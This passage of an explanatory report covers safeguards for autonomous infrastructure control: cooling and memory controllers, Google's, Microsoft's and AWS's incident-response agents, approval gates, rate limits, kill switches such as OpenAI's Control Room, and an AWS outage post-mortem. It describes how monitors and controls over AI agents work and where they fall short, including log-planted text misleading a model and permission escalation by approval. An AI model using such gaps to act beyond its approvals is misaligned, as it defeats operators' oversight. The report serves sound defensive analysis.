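where α sets how cautious it is. As an invented example, suppose water must stay at or below 10°C and α is 2. The software discards a setting with an average prediction of 9.0°C and a spread of 0.8°C, because 9.0 + 1.6 exceeds 10. It keeps one with a higher prediction of 9.4°C but a spread of only 0.2°C. It then usually chooses the combination with the lowest energy use, again adding a penalty for uncertainty, but sometimes tries a less certain one to learn from the result.

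Because people no longer approved each decision, they had to write down the limits in advance, which was hard. Facility managers could easily recognise a dangerous situation but had never had to list every one. They and the engineers eventually defined 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings, but they made some mistakes. At times the limits conflicted and left the software with no permitted action. Other limits forbade actions that the conventional controller took regularly, and the team relaxed them.

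The team also found that a model can predict well and still be unfit to make decisions. The conventional controller had nearly always chosen the same settings in the same conditions, so the AI could predict energy use with a low average error from weather and demand while ignoring the settings. The engineers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as expected. For example, running a second chiller when demand is low should increase energy use. A company that trains an agent on records of its engineers' repairs could face a similar problem if the engineers nearly always responded to a given symptom the same way.

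### Learned cooling control in 2025 and 2026

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021. The controller sets only how much air the supply fans deliver, while existing software still controls temperature and humidity. Meta trained the controller in a simulation of the building to avoid experimenting on live servers, and the simulation included weather that had not yet occurred at the site. During the pilot, the fans used 20 percent less energy on average, the site used 4 percent less water, and temperatures stayed within their limits.

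Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company had extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres by August 2026. It repeats the savings from the pilot but gives no figures for the wider fleet. Most of Meta's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, so the experience with fans may not apply to them.

*LC-Opt* (2025) tested controllers for liquid cooling in simulation. Conventional rules kept server temperatures in the ideal range 77 percent of the time. A learned controller that could not adjust the coolant valves did so 65 percent of the time. With control of the valves, it matched the conventional rules on temperature and cut the cooling towers' average power by 8 percent. Restricting a controller can therefore make it less safe if the restriction removes an action it needs.

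Other live evidence comes from shorter or smaller deployments. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller in a large production data centre for a total of 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. The controller cut cooling energy use by 14 to 21 percent and broke no safety limits. The data-centre company Equinix reports in *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) that it uses AI for small airflow adjustments at several sites and is considering a broader rollout.

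Some research also suggests that correcting a controller's unsafe actions works better than training it to avoid them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that a controller that learned only from penalties broke temperature limits far more often than one that first imitated existing practice and then had its unsafe actions corrected by software.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes this kind of learned control as still in its early stages in production-scale data centres. Many operators say in surveys that they are reluctant to let AI change settings. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research firm, warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve. It adds that Google's 2016 result remains the industry's best-known benchmark.

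### How Autopilot sets memory limits

Google also uses software to set how much memory and processing power each job may use. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes this system. A job consists of one or more tasks, usually identical copies of a program on different machines. A task that exceeds its processor limit may slow down, but the system may kill a task that exceeds its memory limit, which is called an out-of-memory failure. Job owners therefore tend to set generous limits, and much of the memory they reserve goes unused.

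Autopilot's simpler method records each task's peak memory use every five minutes. In most of its calculations older readings count for less, with a weight of

**2^(−age in hours / 48)**

so a two-day-old reading counts half as much as a new one. The limit depends on how well the job tolerates failures. For the most sensitive jobs, Autopilot starts from the highest recent peak. It then adds a safety margin, usually 10 to 15 percent, and uses the highest recommendation from the past hour. As a result, limits rise quickly but fall slowly.

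A second method uses machine learning to choose among many simple models, which differ in how fast they discount old readings and how much margin they add. Each model looks for the limit with the lowest cost:

**cost = a × readings above the limit + b × readings below it + c if the limit changes**

Readings above the limit represent possible failures, and those below it represent unused memory. The penalty for changing the limit, c, matters because a task with a higher limit may no longer fit on its machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reading above the limit adds a penalty a of 100, each reading below it adds a penalty b of 1, and 10 of 1,000 readings exceed the current limit of 8 gigabytes. Keeping that limit gives a total penalty of 10 × 100 + 990 × 1 = 1,990. Raising it to 10 gigabytes, which covers every reading, gives 1,000 + c, so the model raises the limit if c is below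 990. Autopilot then chooses the model that has performed best for that job, with a further penalty for switching models.

Autopilot learns quickly because it can usually calculate from a job's memory use how well every other memory limit would have worked. An engineer who rolls back a release does not learn what a restart would have done.

### Does Autopilot do better than job owners?

Rzadca and colleagues compared 5,000 jobs in each of four groups over a month. The system kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard limit, but lets it exceed a soft limit unless the whole machine is running short of memory. In the table, a job-day is one job on one day, and a serious job-day is one on which the system killed at least five tasks or a seventh of the job's tasks, whichever was greater.

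| How the limit was set | Average unused share | Job-days without memory failures | Serious job-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the owner, hard | 60% | About 98.7% | 807 |
| By the owner, soft | 46% | 97.5% | 994 |
| By Autopilot's simpler method | 31% | Over 99.5% | 131 |
| By Autopilot's machine learning | 23% | Over 99.5% | 98 |

Owners of large jobs chose whether to use Autopilot, so these groups were not random. Some owners may have kept manual limits because Autopilot handled their jobs badly. Rzadca and colleagues also suspect that owners choose soft limits for jobs with erratic memory use. Google ran randomised tests on small groups of jobs, but a large test was impractical because moving important production jobs required their owners' consent.

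To reduce this problem, the researchers followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. The average unused share fell from 75 percent in the month before to 20 percent in the month after, and the gain persisted the following month. Their wasted memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. Selection cannot explain most of this change, because the same jobs were measured before and after. However, these jobs had more to gain because they started with more unused memory than the average manually managed job. The sample also excludes jobs that failed to migrate. The results therefore don't show how well Autopilot would handle the jobs whose owners declined it.

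The evidence that Autopilot reduced failures is less clear. Job-days with at least one memory failure fell from 348 to 48 among the 500 jobs, but nearly all of these jobs also switched from hard to soft limits, which could prevent some failures by itself. The switch probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because serious job-days were more common among manual jobs with soft limits than among those with hard limits. Part of the improvement probably came from Autopilot changing limits before memory ran out.

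### Giving job owners a way out

Job owners originally had to opt in to Autopilot. After simulations and small trials, Google made it the default for new jobs and for existing jobs that used up to about ten machines in total. Google told owners well in advance and let them opt out, and Rzadca and colleagues report almost no backlash. Owners can also set upper and lower bounds or supply their own method of calculating limits. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for more than 48 percent of resource use across Google's fleet.

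Owners who had not adopted Autopilot could see on a dashboard what it would have done with their jobs. Google tests changes to Autopilot in a similar way. A new method runs first on recorded data, then alongside the live system without affecting it, then on a small fraction of users in one cluster. If it performs well, Google introduces it cluster by cluster, several hours apart, and can roll it back. People approve the method after seeing its results, but not the individual limits it sets.

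Approving each limit change would take a great deal of labour. Owners of 10,000 manually managed jobs changed their limits only 334 times in a month, while Autopilot changes limits a few hundred times as often. At 300 times the owners' rate, it would make over 3,000 changes a day across 10,000 jobs. Approving them at one minute each would take more than 50 hours of work a day.

One of Google's incidents resembles the online shop's memory problem. A new release of a manually managed job leaked memory, and monitoring software began to page engineers at about 17:30. It took until 19:30 for an engineer to raise the job's memory limit. Rzadca and colleagues think Autopilot would probably have raised it early enough to prevent the failures and give engineers time to find the leak and roll back the release. Autopilot could also have hidden the leak from them, a risk of automation that Bainbridge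 warned about.

### How SOL contains a faulty controller

Controllers like Google's depend on good data, a good model and timely decisions. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework, developed at Microsoft and Stanford, for controllers that cannot rely on any of these. Each server in Microsoft's Azure cloud runs small programs alongside customers' software to manage its processors, power and memory. Some of these programs could benefit from learning on the server itself, where they can react within milliseconds. But engineers cannot fully test such a program's model beforehand, because it learns from customers' workloads after it starts running.

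SOL separates the part that learns and predicts from the part that acts, so the program can still act safely when the model is slow or wrong. One test program decides every second whether to overclock a processor, which means running it faster than its normal speed at the cost of more power. It can choose from three speeds and has several safeguards:

- **Bad data:** The program discards readings outside their possible range before the model can learn from them.
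- **Bad models:** It regularly compares the benefit of overclocking with what it would expect at normal speed. If the results are poor, it ignores the model and uses normal speed, while the model continues to learn and may recover.
- **Late decisions:** Predictions expire. If no valid prediction arrives within five seconds, the program returns to normal speed.

Another check turns off overclocking if the processor has had little useful work recently, whatever the model predicts. Site reliability engineers can also run a clean-up command that stops the program and restores normal speed. The command works even if the program has crashed, and engineers can use it without knowing how the program works.

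Wang and colleagues tested the safeguards by introducing faults:

| Fault | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings are invalid | Performance falls 17% | No loss |
| The model always picks the highest speed | Power use rises 268% | Power use rises 18% |
| Predictions stop for 30 seconds | Power use rises 36% | Power use rises 3% |

These experiments used a single server and faults that the designers had anticipated. A range check would not catch a sensor that reports a plausible but wrong value, though the later checks might limit the damage. The safeguards need not take much code. Another program, which lends idle processor cores to other users, had about 1,900 lines in its original version and 1,990 in SOL with all the safeguards.

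### Conditions for running without approval

These systems control different equipment, but people can leave them to act for much the same reasons.

| Condition | Google's cooling | Autopilot | Overclocking under SOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow action range | Cooling settings within fixed limits | Processor and memory limits, number of tasks | Three processor speeds |
| Fast feedback | New readings every five minutes | New usage figures every five minutes | New readings every second |
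| Safe default | Conventional rules | A generous limit, with some waste | Normal speed |
| Cheap reversal | Change the settings again | Raise the limit and restart any killed tasks | Reduce the speed |

All of these conditions have to hold at once. Cooling settings are easy to reverse only if the system detects rising temperatures before the servers overheat, and a fallback helps only if something triggers it in time. A narrow range does not guarantee a small blast radius. Conventional automation has caused large outages by repeating the same simple mistake on many machines at once, which Google guards against by rolling out cluster by cluster.

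A language-model agent with a command line can take a wider range of actions than the cooling controller. The controller can choose a bad temperature, but it cannot delete a customer database. An agent that can run any command may be able to delete one, even if its task is to fix a memory leak.

The agent often lacks a safe default as well. When Google's operators switch off AI control, conventional rules immediately take over a working plant, whereas stopping an agent during an outage leaves the service broken until an engineer repairs it. Doing nothing is safe if the agent was only cutting costs on a healthy service, but not if an outage is already preventing customers from paying.

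Whether an agent gets fast feedback and can easily reverse its actions depends on the task. An agent that adds servers can check within minutes whether response times improve, and can remove the servers again. A change to an order database may allow neither, because monitoring can miss corrupted data and undoing the change can lose orders placed after it.

A company can meet the missing conditions by limiting what the agent can do. For example, the online shop could let the agent set only the number of payment servers, within the existing limits, with an ordinary autoscaler ready to take over. But the autoscaler could probably do that alone. Agents are most useful for unfamiliar failures, where people have not yet worked out which actions are safe or how to recognise a bad result. A practical compromise is to let the agent investigate freely using copies and read-only data, make repairs from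 a short list that meets all four conditions, and ask an engineer before doing anything else.

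## AI agents that respond to incidents in live systems

Google lets an AI agent, AI Operator, repair some failures by itself but requires it to ask an engineer about others, much like the compromise described above. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the agent has run on thousands of incidents. A separate control plane, Actus, checks its proposals and carries them out, so the agent never changes production directly. Microsoft and Amazon sell agents for similar work, with different rules about what needs approval.

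### One alert at Google

Suppose the online shop runs its payment service on Google's systems, and the service's memory use starts to climb at three in the morning. Before the alert reaches anyone, a read-only system called AI Alert spends about two minutes collecting evidence from monitoring data, logs, recent changes and dependency maps. It attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the original data.

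AI Operator then tests several explanations in parallel, such as the new release, a surge in traffic or a failing database. Google gives it examples of how experts investigated similar incidents. The engineer on call can follow each step in a central display, comment on it or redirect the agent. If the agent hands the incident over, it posts its whole investigation to the incident record, so the engineer does not have to start again.

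In this case, AI Operator blames the release and proposes a rollback. Actus handles the proposal in five stages:

1. It offers the agent a list of repair tools, filtered for the situation. When the agent chooses one, Actus fills in details such as the version to restore and produces a concrete plan.
2. It performs a dry run, confirms that the action concerns an open incident, and looks for conflicting actions already under way.
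3. It scores the risk under current conditions. These include other incidents, releases in progress, the time of day and the service's error budget, which is the amount of failure its owners will tolerate over a period.
4. It executes the plan if the agent has permission to act alone and the risk is low. If the risk is high or production looks abnormal, it sends an engineer an approval request instead.
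5. It keeps querying the infrastructure until it knows whether the operation succeeded or failed.

AI Operator also waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears, because a rollback can finish correctly without fixing the shop's problem. Neither this check nor the first would catch silently corrupted orders.

If the alert persists, the agent investigates again and proposes another repair. Each new attempt must pass through Actus, which makes the run of harmful repairs that Hochstein feared less likely. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how many times the agent may try before it must call someone.

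Engineers currently have to approve AI Operator's proposals for critical operations, while the agent handles minor incidents alone. Google wants it to resolve routine, predictable problems without approval, such as a local capacity shortage or a familiar kind of temporary task failure. Rolling back all forty servers of a payment service would presumably count as critical, and restarting one of them as minor. Google has not published how it separates critical from minor cases or what share of incidents falls into each group.

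### Why a separate system carries out repairs

A language model can misread an incident, and an attacker can plant text in a log to mislead the model. Actus therefore applies fixed checks that do not depend on how convincing the agent's reasoning is. Engineers can test these checks like other software and keep them when they replace the model.

For example, to drain a cell, which means taking a group of servers out of traffic, the agent has to send a request and cannot run a script to do it directly. The control plane checks that the remaining servers have enough capacity and that the request stays within a global rate limit. An engineer's request would have to meet the same conditions. Google wants infrastructure tools that cannot take down production by themselves, whoever uses them.

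The check for conflicting actions addresses a weakness of STRATUS, the research system that undoes failed repairs. STRATUS's guarantee doesn't hold if anyone else changes the live system during a repair.

However, a safe repair can still be useless. Actus can confirm that the other cells could absorb the traffic, but this does not show that draining the cell will fix the problem. Confirming that an incident is open does not show that the agent has diagnosed it correctly. Both systems can also act on bad data, such as monitoring that overstates the spare capacity.

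Sending risky requests to people also adds to their work when they are busiest. Production is most likely to look abnormal during a large outage, when every minute matters, so on-call engineers will get most of their approval requests then, and those requests will concern the hardest cases. The arrangement works only if someone has enough time to review them.

### Separate identities and rate limits

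An agent that uses an engineer's account has all of that engineer's permissions, including many it does not need. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that a single faulty prompt could then bring down Google's global serving infrastructure. Google instead requires each agent to have its own identity and to receive only the permissions it needs, when it needs them.

Separate identities also let software reserve some actions for people and record which agent made each change. They make it easier to stop every agent during an emergency without locking out the engineers who have to repair the service.

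Rate limits slow the spread of a mistake. For example, an agent that restarts one server every ten seconds can restart all forty payment servers in under seven minutes. With a limit of one restart every five minutes, the same mistake takes more than three hours, which gives an engineer a realistic chance to notice it. Google also requires automatic circuit breakers, which cut off an agent that is stuck in a loop or using too many resources.

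A rate limit does not help when a single action can cause the harm. An agent can delete an order database with one command, so the safeguard has to be denying it permission to do so, requiring approval first, or keeping a backup.

### How an agent earns autonomy

Under Google's approach, called progressive authorization, an agent starts at L2, where it prepares repairs and a person approves them. It moves to L3 only for specific kinds of incident, after it has shown a sustained and statistically significant success rate, measured against repairs that human experts have verified.

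Google grades its records of past repairs as Bronze, Silver or Gold. Software labels the Bronze records using rules of thumb. It also generates the Silver records, but calibrates its confidence in them against the Gold records, which experts have checked. Reviewers regularly check a varied sample of incidents to produce more Gold records.

Wrong labels distort an agent's score. Suppose an agent chooses the right repair in 95 percent of incidents, but 10 percent of the labels are wrong. If their mistakes are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, the agent agrees with the label only 85.5 percent of the time and looks worse than it is. An agent that tends to make the same mistakes as the labelling software can look better than it is, which is more dangerous.

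Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and software with fixed rules grades the proposed repair. The repair must exactly match the verified record, including the program and version, so a vague suggestion to "roll back" fails.

Exact matching is a strict test of what the agent chooses to do, but not of what happens afterwards. In Incident-Arena, agents often took every correct action and still failed. Before giving an agent L3 permissions, a company would also want evidence from repairs that people approved and software carried out.

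The way Google collects Gold records could also introduce errors. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, software proposes which repair worked, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. This saves tedious work, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that tired engineers will accept some wrong proposals. Those mistakes would become part of the standard for judging agents. Google could measure how often this happens by having a second expert label a sample of incidents without seeing the software's proposal.

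Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not give the success rate an agent needs for promotion. It takes about 300 consecutive correct decisions to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent is right at least 99 percent of the time. Google may see that many similar incidents, but the online shop probably won't. Ten successful rollbacks in a row might convince the shop's engineers, but at the same confidence level, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as about 26 percent.

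### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft lets customers decide when Azure SRE Agent can act without approval. In its documentation, it advises them to start in Review mode, where the agent proposes actions for approval, and to move to Autonomous mode once they are "confident in the pattern". Agents that only monitor can use a ReadOnly setting. In an October 2025 update, Microsoft said that, by default, the agent makes no changes to Azure resources without explicit human approval.

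Customers choose a mode for each response plan and scheduled task, according to Microsoft's guide to access control. The shop could therefore let the agent restart servers in a test environment by itself but require approval for anything that affects payments. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure.

The agent can perform any operation that an engineer can perform by typing an Azure command, as long as it has permission. This includes restarting an application, resizing a virtual machine and changing who has access to a resource. In Autonomous mode, operators therefore have to rely largely on permissions to prevent unwanted actions that they could reject at an approval gate in Review mode.

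In this design, an action needs both permission and approval, which are separate. Microsoft's instructions for executing repairs describe two buttons an engineer may see. "Approve action" means the agent has sufficient permissions and is waiting for approval. "Grant permissions" means Azure has denied the agent access, and the agent is asking to use an administrator's credentials instead. Microsoft states that the agent returns to its own identity after the operation and does not keep the administrator's permissions.

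The second button overrides a limit that somebody may have set deliberately, but an engineer in a hurry could easily treat it the same as the first. If the shop gave the agent read-only access because it did not trust the agent with the payment servers, a routine click on "Grant permissions" would undo that decision for one operation. The agent can make this request even in Autonomous mode, which therefore does not guarantee a repair without human involvement.

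Only administrators can approve actions in Review mode, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*. The rule keeps junior staff from authorising changes they do not understand. It also lengthens an outage if the only administrator is asleep.

The enforced approval gate applies to operations on Azure infrastructure. Microsoft says other actions follow the customer's response plan. A team that connects the agent to other services has to check separately what the agent may do there, especially when an action cannot be undone. Microsoft's more recent documentation also describes approval policies for individual tools, and connections to Google's cloud start with read-only access.

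### Amazon's DevOps Agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, takes a stricter approach. AWS reports that it released DevOps Agent for general use in March 2026, after a preview that began in December 2025. The agent could investigate failures and write repair plans, but customers had to make the changes. On 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, it became able to create and modify resources when explicitly asked. This feature is off by default, and every change needs approval even after a customer turns it on.

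Three limits apply to each change. The customer gives the agent a role, which sets the most it can do in the account. AWS maintains a list of operations that the agent supports. When a person approves an operation, the agent receives temporary credentials that work only for that operation and the resources involved. Approval to change one network route therefore does not allow the agent to change a database, even if its role would permit both.

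Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested this with two deliberate faults. The first was a missing firewall rule that cut an application off from its database. The agent diagnosed the problem and planned to restore the rule, but it could not do so, even though its role permitted the operation, because AWS's list did not include it. The second fault was a broken network route. The agent asked for approval to add the route, Takayama clicked "Approve", and the application recovered.

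The two staged faults show that the list of supported operations can block a harmless and correct repair, but they are too few to show how reliable the agent is. During a real outage, an engineer would have to make the first repair by hand, so the company still needs someone who knows how to do it.

AWS also forbids the agent from taking some actions even with human approval. The agent will not delete servers, databases or storage, or change the boundaries that limit permissions, including its own. AWS reasons that people should delete resources themselves, using their own credentials. The ban covers deleting data without a backup, the action for which human review seemed most valuable in the earlier cost calculations. A person deleting resources can still make a mistake, but not by approving an agent's request out of habit.

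By December 2026, AWS had begun calling the product AWS Ops Agent in its documentation. AWS's *Document history* lists new instructions that month for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping the plan, and rolling back its changes. Approving each stage separately is useful if an engineer can see its effect before starting the next. For the payment service, the first stage might roll back four servers and the second the other thirty-six.

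AWS has also published an example pipeline that automates more of the process. DevOps Agent passes its plan to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which changes the software and opens a pull request. A person reviews the code, and approval triggers its release. The reviewer must therefore judge both the quality of the code and the safety of installing it now in one decision. A reviewer who looks only at the code could miss that traffic is at its peak.

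The three companies' rules differ most in what an agent may do without asking:

| | Google's AI Operator | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes at the start | Need approval | Need approval | Switched off |
| Changes without approval | Minor incidents | Wherever the customer selects Autonomous mode | None, as of August 2026 |
| Possible actions | A selected set of repair tools | Any Azure command that permissions allow | Operations on AWS's list, with no deletions |
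| Who sets the limits | Google's own engineers | Mainly the customer | AWS and the customer |

### Mathematical proof in place of approval

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service meant to let customers' agents act without waiting for a person. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that customers write rules for an agent and the service uses automated reasoning, a branch of computer science that proves logical statements, to verify that the agent will stay within them. Unlike testing, which can cover only the situations engineers try, a proof covers every situation in its mathematical model.

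A rule for the online shop might require at least thirty payment servers to run at all times. A proof that the agent can never break this rule would protect the shop better than a reviewer who catches most violations. But the proof would not show that thirty servers are enough on the busiest shopping day of the year, or that a rollback is the right repair for a particular failure.

People also have to think of every rule that matters, which proved hard even for the cooling plants in Luo and colleagues' experiment, and formal proof cannot supply a rule they miss. It is most useful for prohibitions that people can state precisely, and it frees reviewers for decisions that depend on judgement.

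### Stopping an agent

During a severe outage, engineers can use Google's Red Button, part of Actus, to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 permissions across all of Google's systems. If they revoke L3 permissions, agents can still investigate and propose repairs, but a person has to approve each change.

Pausing an agent does not undo the changes it has already made. If an engineer pauses it halfway through a rollback, twenty payment servers may have the old release and twenty the new one, and the two releases may not work together. Before taking over, engineers need to know which changes the agent has completed. According to its security documentation, AWS keeps a record of its agent's activity that nobody can alter, which could help with this.

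Microsoft lists commands to pause, resume and deactivate Azure SRE Agent among its management tools. A company should test beforehand whether any such command interrupts an operation already under way or only prevents the next one.

OpenAI has built a stop mechanism for a different situation, in which AI models are the jobs running on the infrastructure. Its *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model's output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

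凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how OpenAI's Control Room system pauses research jobs. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the models in these jobs. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause a job directly by sending its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. A pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because that software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

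An agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue seven more in that time. Blocking the agent's output also does not by itself stop a script that it started earlier and that now runs without the model. Control Room therefore cannot replace limits on what a job can access when that job could destroy data within seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines monitoring with sandboxes, isolated environments for running models.

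The 35 seconds also start only when someone or something decides to stop the job. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI halts the process if staff reviewing an alert cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent issuing one command every five seconds could issue 360 in that time. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored jobs use.

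That rule has an important advantage over a time-limited veto, in which the software acts if nobody objects. At OpenAI, the job stops if nobody responds, so a sleeping or overloaded reviewer loses research time but does not let a dangerous job continue.

Control Room applies the same principle to its own failures. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software "fails closed", refusing all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. This suits research, because a training job can usually wait. But an agent repairing the payment service may be halfway through a rollback while customers are unable to pay, so its operators also need a way to finish or reverse the repair while Control Room is down.

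### What operators' figures can show

Google has published two figures for faster mitigation, but neither measures the effect of AI Operator. The first is the 10 percent reduction in the A/B test of incident hypotheses. The second is for Investigation Dashboards, which assemble the evidence for a particular incident and run automatic checks that product teams wrote. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that mean time to mitigate was roughly 44 percent lower for incidents the dashboards support. People still decided what to do in both cases, so the figures provide little evidence about the benefit of letting an agent act.

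The 44 percent figure is also harder to interpret than the 10 percent figure. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not describe it as the result of a randomised test or explain what they compared. If they compared incidents before and after the dashboards were introduced, other new tools may have contributed. If they compared supported incidents with the rest, the supported ones may have been easier from the start, because teams write automatic checks for problems they already know.

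An invented example shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose familiar incidents take 30 minutes to mitigate and unfamiliar ones take 80, with or without a dashboard. Incidents with a dashboard average 35 minutes if 90 percent of them are familiar, and those without one average 62.5 minutes if only 35 percent are. The incidents with a dashboard are 44 percent shorter, even though the dashboards made no difference. The real dashboards probably help, since they save engineers from searching through many separate displays, but the published figure does not measure how much.

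Other figures measure activity more than results. Automatic anomaly detection increased the dashboards' findings by 195 percent, but this is an improvement only if enough of the extra findings are relevant. Google also credits Detectr, which detects outages from users' complaints, with reducing the effect on customers by hundreds of hours in total. Nobody outside Google can tell whether this is a large reduction without knowing the number of outages or the period covered.

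Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe one incident that AI Operator diagnosed and repaired correctly and another in which it did neither. After the failure, a language model critiqued the agent's reasoning and filed a bug with a plan for improving it. This is evidence that Google looks for the agent's mistakes. But Google has published no error rate for actions the agent took without approval, and the "thousands of incidents" include cases in which a person approved or made the repair.

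Google could probably calculate that rate, because it stores a record of every run. If AI Operator had acted alone in 3,000 incidents and never made one worse, Google could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000, well under the earlier example's break-even rate of one in 200. The rate would be more useful if Google broke it down by type of action.

AWS customers can request a quality review of an investigation the agent has completed, and since November 2026 AWS has also offered automatic reviews of a sample. The reviews cover only whether the investigation was helpful, so a customer who wants to know whether repairs are safe has to keep a separate count of approved changes that failed or caused new problems.

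These companies all have reasons to present their systems favourably. Microsoft and Amazon sell their agents, and Google's own staff wrote its white paper. Their documents are good evidence of which controls exist and which ones the companies consider necessary, but much weaker evidence of how often those controls fail, partly because companies that publish their successes don't have to publish the incidents their agents made worse.

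## What outage reports show about conventional automation

A company can keep quiet about an agent that made a minor incident worse, but not about an outage that millions of people noticed. After a large failure, cloud providers often publish a post-incident report, or post-mortem. These reports usually cover the root cause, the factors that made the incident worse, the immediate fix, the work in progress and the plan for avoiding a repeat, according to a conference presentation by APNIC (2021), the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific.

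These reports concern conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote. They are relevant to AI agents because an agent would change the same kinds of systems, and engineers would have to recover from its mistakes under similar conditions.

A post-incident report is strong evidence of how one failure happened, because the company has the logs and source code and can question the engineers involved. But the report rarely includes how many times the same software worked, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The company also decides what to include. APNIC's presentation criticised the handling of incidents as "PR exercises" and argued that internet outages had become a matter of public safety.

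An official investigation may not fill the gaps. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) argues that the US Securities and Exchange Commission's detailed document on a 2012 accident at a trading firm cannot serve as a post-mortem. One of a post-mortem's two main goals is to explain how the event happened, whereas a regulator must also establish whether the firm broke the rules.

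### How Amazon's software deleted an address

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage at AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted many of the company's cloud services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that manages addresses for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend.

Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which point to load balancers that spread incoming requests across servers. The records have to change whenever AWS adds load balancers or one fails, and AWS considers automation crucial for keeping them up to date.

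The automation has two parts. A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each DynamoDB address and how much traffic each load balancer should receive. Three programs called Enactors then apply the plan. They work independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

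The failure involved two Enactors, called A and B here. The plan numbers are invented.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than plan 99, and begins updating the addresses one by one. Unusual delays force it to retry several of them.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner keeps writing plans and reaches plan 140.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 140 and quickly applies it to every address.
4. Enactor B then starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
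5. At the same moment, Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. Its check took place long before, so nothing stops it.
6. The clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old, although it is now in use. The main address record becomes empty.

This is a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes finish in a particular order. Running several Enactors protected AWS against the failure of any one of them but also made this fault possible.

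The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. The automation therefore could not repair the record, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

### Fourteen hours of recovery

The record became empty at 11:48 PM Pacific time. By 12:38 AM, 50 minutes later, engineers had identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source of the problem. By 1:15 AM, they had made temporary fixes that reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored all the addresses by 2:25 AM.

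However, AWS says the outage ended at 2:20 PM, nearly twelve hours later. Most of the delay came from other automatic systems that relied on DynamoDB.

One of them manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. It holds a temporary lease on each server and renews it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Virtual machines that were already running kept working during the outage, but the leases gradually expired, and EC2 cannot start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that its attempts timed out before they finished. It put them back in the queue, which grew longer, and the software stopped making progress.

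AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies cautiously, to avoid further damage. At 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the lease software, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease again. In Clark and colleagues' benchmark, AI agents did badly on self-sustaining overloads like this one, so relying on an agent for such a recovery would be risky.

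New virtual machines could now start, but the software that gives them their network settings had its own backlog, so many machines entered service before they could communicate properly. Another automatic system, which checks the health of AWS's load balancers, removed some of these machines when they failed a test and put them back when they passed the next one. The constant changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results. These delays triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a group of data centres that appears to have failed, and this took working equipment out of service when capacity was already short.

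Monitoring software detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off automatic failover. This returned the healthy load balancers to service and ended the extra connection errors. The engineers switched failover back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

Automatic repairs also made matters worse in other services. After health checks failed, automated systems removed machines behind Lambda, a service that runs short programs, while AWS still could not reliably start replacements. Software for Redshift, a data-analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, and left customers' systems unavailable while it waited for new machines. AWS finished restoring those systems at 4:05 AM on 21 October. Each response would have been sensible if one machine had failed and the rest of AWS had been working.

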